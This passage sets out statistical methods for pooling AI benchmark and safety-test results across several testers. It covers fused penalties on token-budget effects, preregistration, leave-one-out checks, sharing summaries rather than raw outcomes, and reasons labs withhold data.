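The following model is illustrative and doesn't come from a published analysis of AI tests. It adds one term to the Rasch formula with protocol effects and uses the penalty from Wang, Wang and Song's regional analysis.

log-odds of a pass = θₘ + γₜ − bᵢ + βₜx

As before, θₘ is the ability of model m, γₜ is the protocol effect of tester t, and bᵢ is the difficulty of item i. The new variable x is a setting that testers vary, such as the token limit. If x is the number of times the limit has doubled from a shared baseline, βₜ is the gain in log-odds from one doubling at tester t.

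The analyst chooses the values that minimise

−(log-likelihood of all outcomes) + λ × (the sum of |βₜ − βᵤ| over every pair of testers t and u)

The penalty applies only to the budget effects βₜ, because fusing the abilities or the protocol effects could hide or misattribute a real difference between models. Tang and Song's software has no setting for leaving a coefficient both separate and unpenalised, so an analyst would have to adapt it or use other software.

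Most items will be run by only one tester, with too few attempts to estimate each item's difficulty without constraints. The analyst can treat the difficulties as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimate its spread. The analyst also has to fix one tester's protocol effect at zero to give the scale a reference point.

Which effects the analyst can estimate depends on whether the testers share models and items. If they share models but not items, γₜ combines the effect of tester t's protocol with the average difficulty of its items. Comparisons between models are still valid, provided that the items and protocols don't favour particular models. If the testers share neither, the analyst can't compare one tester's models with another's, but can still estimate the budget effects, because each tester compares its own runs under different limits.

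Estimating each tester's budget effect, βₜ, requires every tester to vary the budget. If one tester used the same budget throughout, its γₜ can offset any change in its βₜ, so the penalty can pull βₜ to the other testers' value without worsening the fit. The output would then list a budget effect for a tester who never measured one. The analyst should leave that effect blank.

The statistical model also assumes that the budget effect is the same for every AI model at a given tester. The effect can differ even within a single AI model, as it did for GPT-6 Astra under the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses. An analyst who suspects such a difference should estimate separate effects before fusing any.

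### Decisions to make before seeing the results

Analysts first need to choose the quantity to estimate. Several testers could measure how much doubling the token limit, from a baseline of 2.5 million, raises the log-odds of solving puzzles like Cybench's with safeguards off, whereas "How good are frontier models at hacking?" is too vague. The French institute for AI evaluation, whose advice UK AISI's page summarises, recommends starting from the decision that the work will inform and asking which results would change it. For instance, a pooled average is the wrong target for a regulator who wants to know the worst case.

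The analyst then records which models and items the testers share. One table has a row for each exact model version and a column for each tester, and a second table covers the items. Matching items by their text is safer than matching them by ID number, as the Entity-Matching runs showed. Comparing all the models requires a link between every pair of testers, either directly or through other testers, and preferably at least two anchors for each link.

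This table often shows that the analysis can't work, which is better to learn before fitting a statistical model. If two labs each tested only their own AI model, the analyst can publish the labs' scores separately or ask one lab to run an anchor.

Rules for when not to pool also belong in the plan. Some concern the design:

- The testers measured different quantities, for example with safeguards on and off, and nobody can rescore or rerun the tests.
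- A scoring fault or missing outputs affected one tester's results.
- Two anchors give clearly different estimates of the same protocol effect.
- One tester confirmed a serious safety failure. That finding should stand alone, whatever the average.

The plan should also set a limit on acceptable disagreement in the results. An analyst who sees the results before choosing λ can pick a value that merges an inconvenient estimate with the others or one that keeps it separate, and can defend either choice.

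After their first joint test, the government institutes discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. Public records contain little sign of this so far. Reuel and colleagues' format has a field for a link to a preregistration plan, but the field is empty for all 635 benchmarks in their collection.

### Fitting, checking and reporting

The analyst chooses λ by fitting the model to some items and testing its predictions on others. All attempts at an item, including those by different testers, must stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the model can learn an item's difficulty from one attempt and use it to predict another, making its predictions look better than they would be on new items. Clusters of related items, such as OpenAI's sets of three questions on one laboratory procedure, must also stay together.

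If there are only a few small test sets, held-out items can't reliably determine the penalty strength, λ. The analyst should instead choose λ based on earlier experiments on how much the effect varies between testers, and report the estimates at several values of λ.

Suppose four testers have each measured the effect of doubling the budget, with a variance of 0.1 (a standard error of 0.32). To keep the arithmetic simple, we use a squared-error loss for each estimate and set λ to 1.

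| Tester | Separate | Fused | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| D | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

Reporting all three columns lets readers see how the penalty changed the estimates. The merged column doesn't show that D found a larger budget harmful. The fused column keeps D separate but raises its estimate and lowers the estimate for the other three below their average of 0.70.

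Leaving out one tester at a time checks whether the other testers' results predict its effect. Without D, the merged estimate is 0.70, which is 1.20 above D's result. The standard error of that difference is √(0.1 + 0.1/3), or 0.37, so D is 3.3 standard errors from the rest. By the same calculation, A is 1.8 standard errors from the rest, B is 1.1 and C is 0.4.

If the plan set the limit at 2.5 standard errors, D fails. If all four testers had equal true effects, a failure would occur at most about 5% of the time. The analyst would report D separately and pool the other three without a penalty, which gives 0.70 with a standard error of 0.18. That standard error is somewhat too small because the analyst used the same data to choose which testers to pool.

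The next step is to find out why D differs. A time limit may have stopped its longer runs, making the larger token budget useless. The logs seem a good place to start, because the gap in the 2024 GSM8K exercise disappeared once the institutes had read theirs.

This check can test only the budget effects, not the estimated abilities, because the other testers' data contain no information about the left-out tester's protocol. To test the abilities, the analyst can leave out one anchor and predict its score from the remaining anchors.

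### When labs can share only summaries

Some analyses need only summaries, which a lab may be willing to share even if it won't share raw outcomes. The earlier example with two labs and one pass rate used only four counts. Counts of passes and failures for each combination of AI model and settings give exactly the same fit as the raw data if the only covariates are settings, such as the token limit, and the statistical model has no item difficulties.

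For more complicated models, each lab can fit an agreed model to its own data and send the estimates with their variances and covariances. The analyst replaces each lab's loss with a squared-error approximation:

½(β − β̂ₖ)ᵀVₖ⁻¹(β − β̂ₖ)

Here β̂ₖ is lab k's set of estimates and the matrix Vₖ describes their errors. With one coefficient, this is the squared error divided by twice the variance, as in the two-lab example. The approximation works well for large test sets but poorly for small ones, and it breaks down when a score is 0% or 100%. It is therefore least reliable for labs with small test sets, which need pooling most, and for safety tests that found no failures.

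Labs can avoid the approximation by exchanging summaries repeatedly. The analyst sends out trial values of the coefficients, each lab calculates the slope of its own loss at those values, and the analyst adds the slopes and uses the sum to choose better values. Because the total loss is the sum of the labs' losses, this gives the same estimates as pooling the raw data, as long as every item belongs to only one lab. A shared item has the same difficulty for all labs, so they would have to treat that difficulty as another common coefficient.

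With all these methods, the analyst has only summaries and so can't rescore a run under another rule, notice that a harness truncated every answer to nothing, or see that two testers disagree on only the ten items that need a web browser. Summaries also lose precision. In the o1 test, estimating the gap between o1 and the newer Claude from two scores and their standard errors gave more than twice the error of estimating it from the puzzle-by-puzzle results. A lab could calculate the paired difference itself, but the analyst has to know in advance to ask for it.

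As a middle course, a lab can release every outcome and its settings but replace the item's text with a code. If the labs calculate the codes from the text with a shared secret key, identical items get identical codes, and outsiders can't check guesses about the text against them. The analyst can still match results on the same item and look for items that behave differently at different testers. Rescoring would still need the answers themselves, which labs could show to a trusted third party.

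### Why labs withhold results

Some of the reasons for keeping test items private are good. Published items can end up in training data, which is one reason the UK institute gives for keeping its hacking tasks private. Items about biological weapons or ways to get around a model's safeguards could also help someone cause harm, and the UK institute published none of its biology findings on o1. Canada's institute otherwise argues for maximum transparency, but it recommends "selective disclosure", which would withhold such datasets and techniques.

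These reasons apply mainly to the items and answers, much less to a table of coded outcomes, and hardly at all to a token limit or temperature. Jiang and colleagues point out that every benchmark run already produces item-level results, which testers routinely discard once they have the average. They accept that law or ethics will sometimes prevent a release, and propose that the community track where each item has appeared and report contamination.

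Labs also have self-interested reasons to withhold data. Item-level results show which tasks a model fails, which could embarrass its developer or help competitors and attackers. Detailed settings may reveal how a company gets the best performance from its model. A developer whose protocol is unusually favourable has little to gain from pooling, because a shared anchor would expose the advantage.

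Selective publication can distort a pooled estimate more than any choice of λ. Suppose a safeguard has no effect, and many labs test it with 40 separate items under each setting, so each result has a standard error of 11.2 points. If labs publish only results that favour the safeguard, the average published effect will be about 8.9 points. With ten such results, an analyst who doesn't know about the unpublished results would calculate a standard error of 3.5 points and conclude that the safeguard works. A fused penalty doesn't correct this bias, because the published results are similar and fuse easily.

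Leaving out one tester wouldn't reveal this either, since all the published results have the same bias. The analyst needs to know how many tests the labs ran, including those they didn't publish. Labs could provide that count by registering each test before running it, even if the items stay secret. Testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, also helps because a company has less reason to hide a rival's bad result than its own. It may have more reason to hide a rival's good result, so the register would have to cover those tests too.
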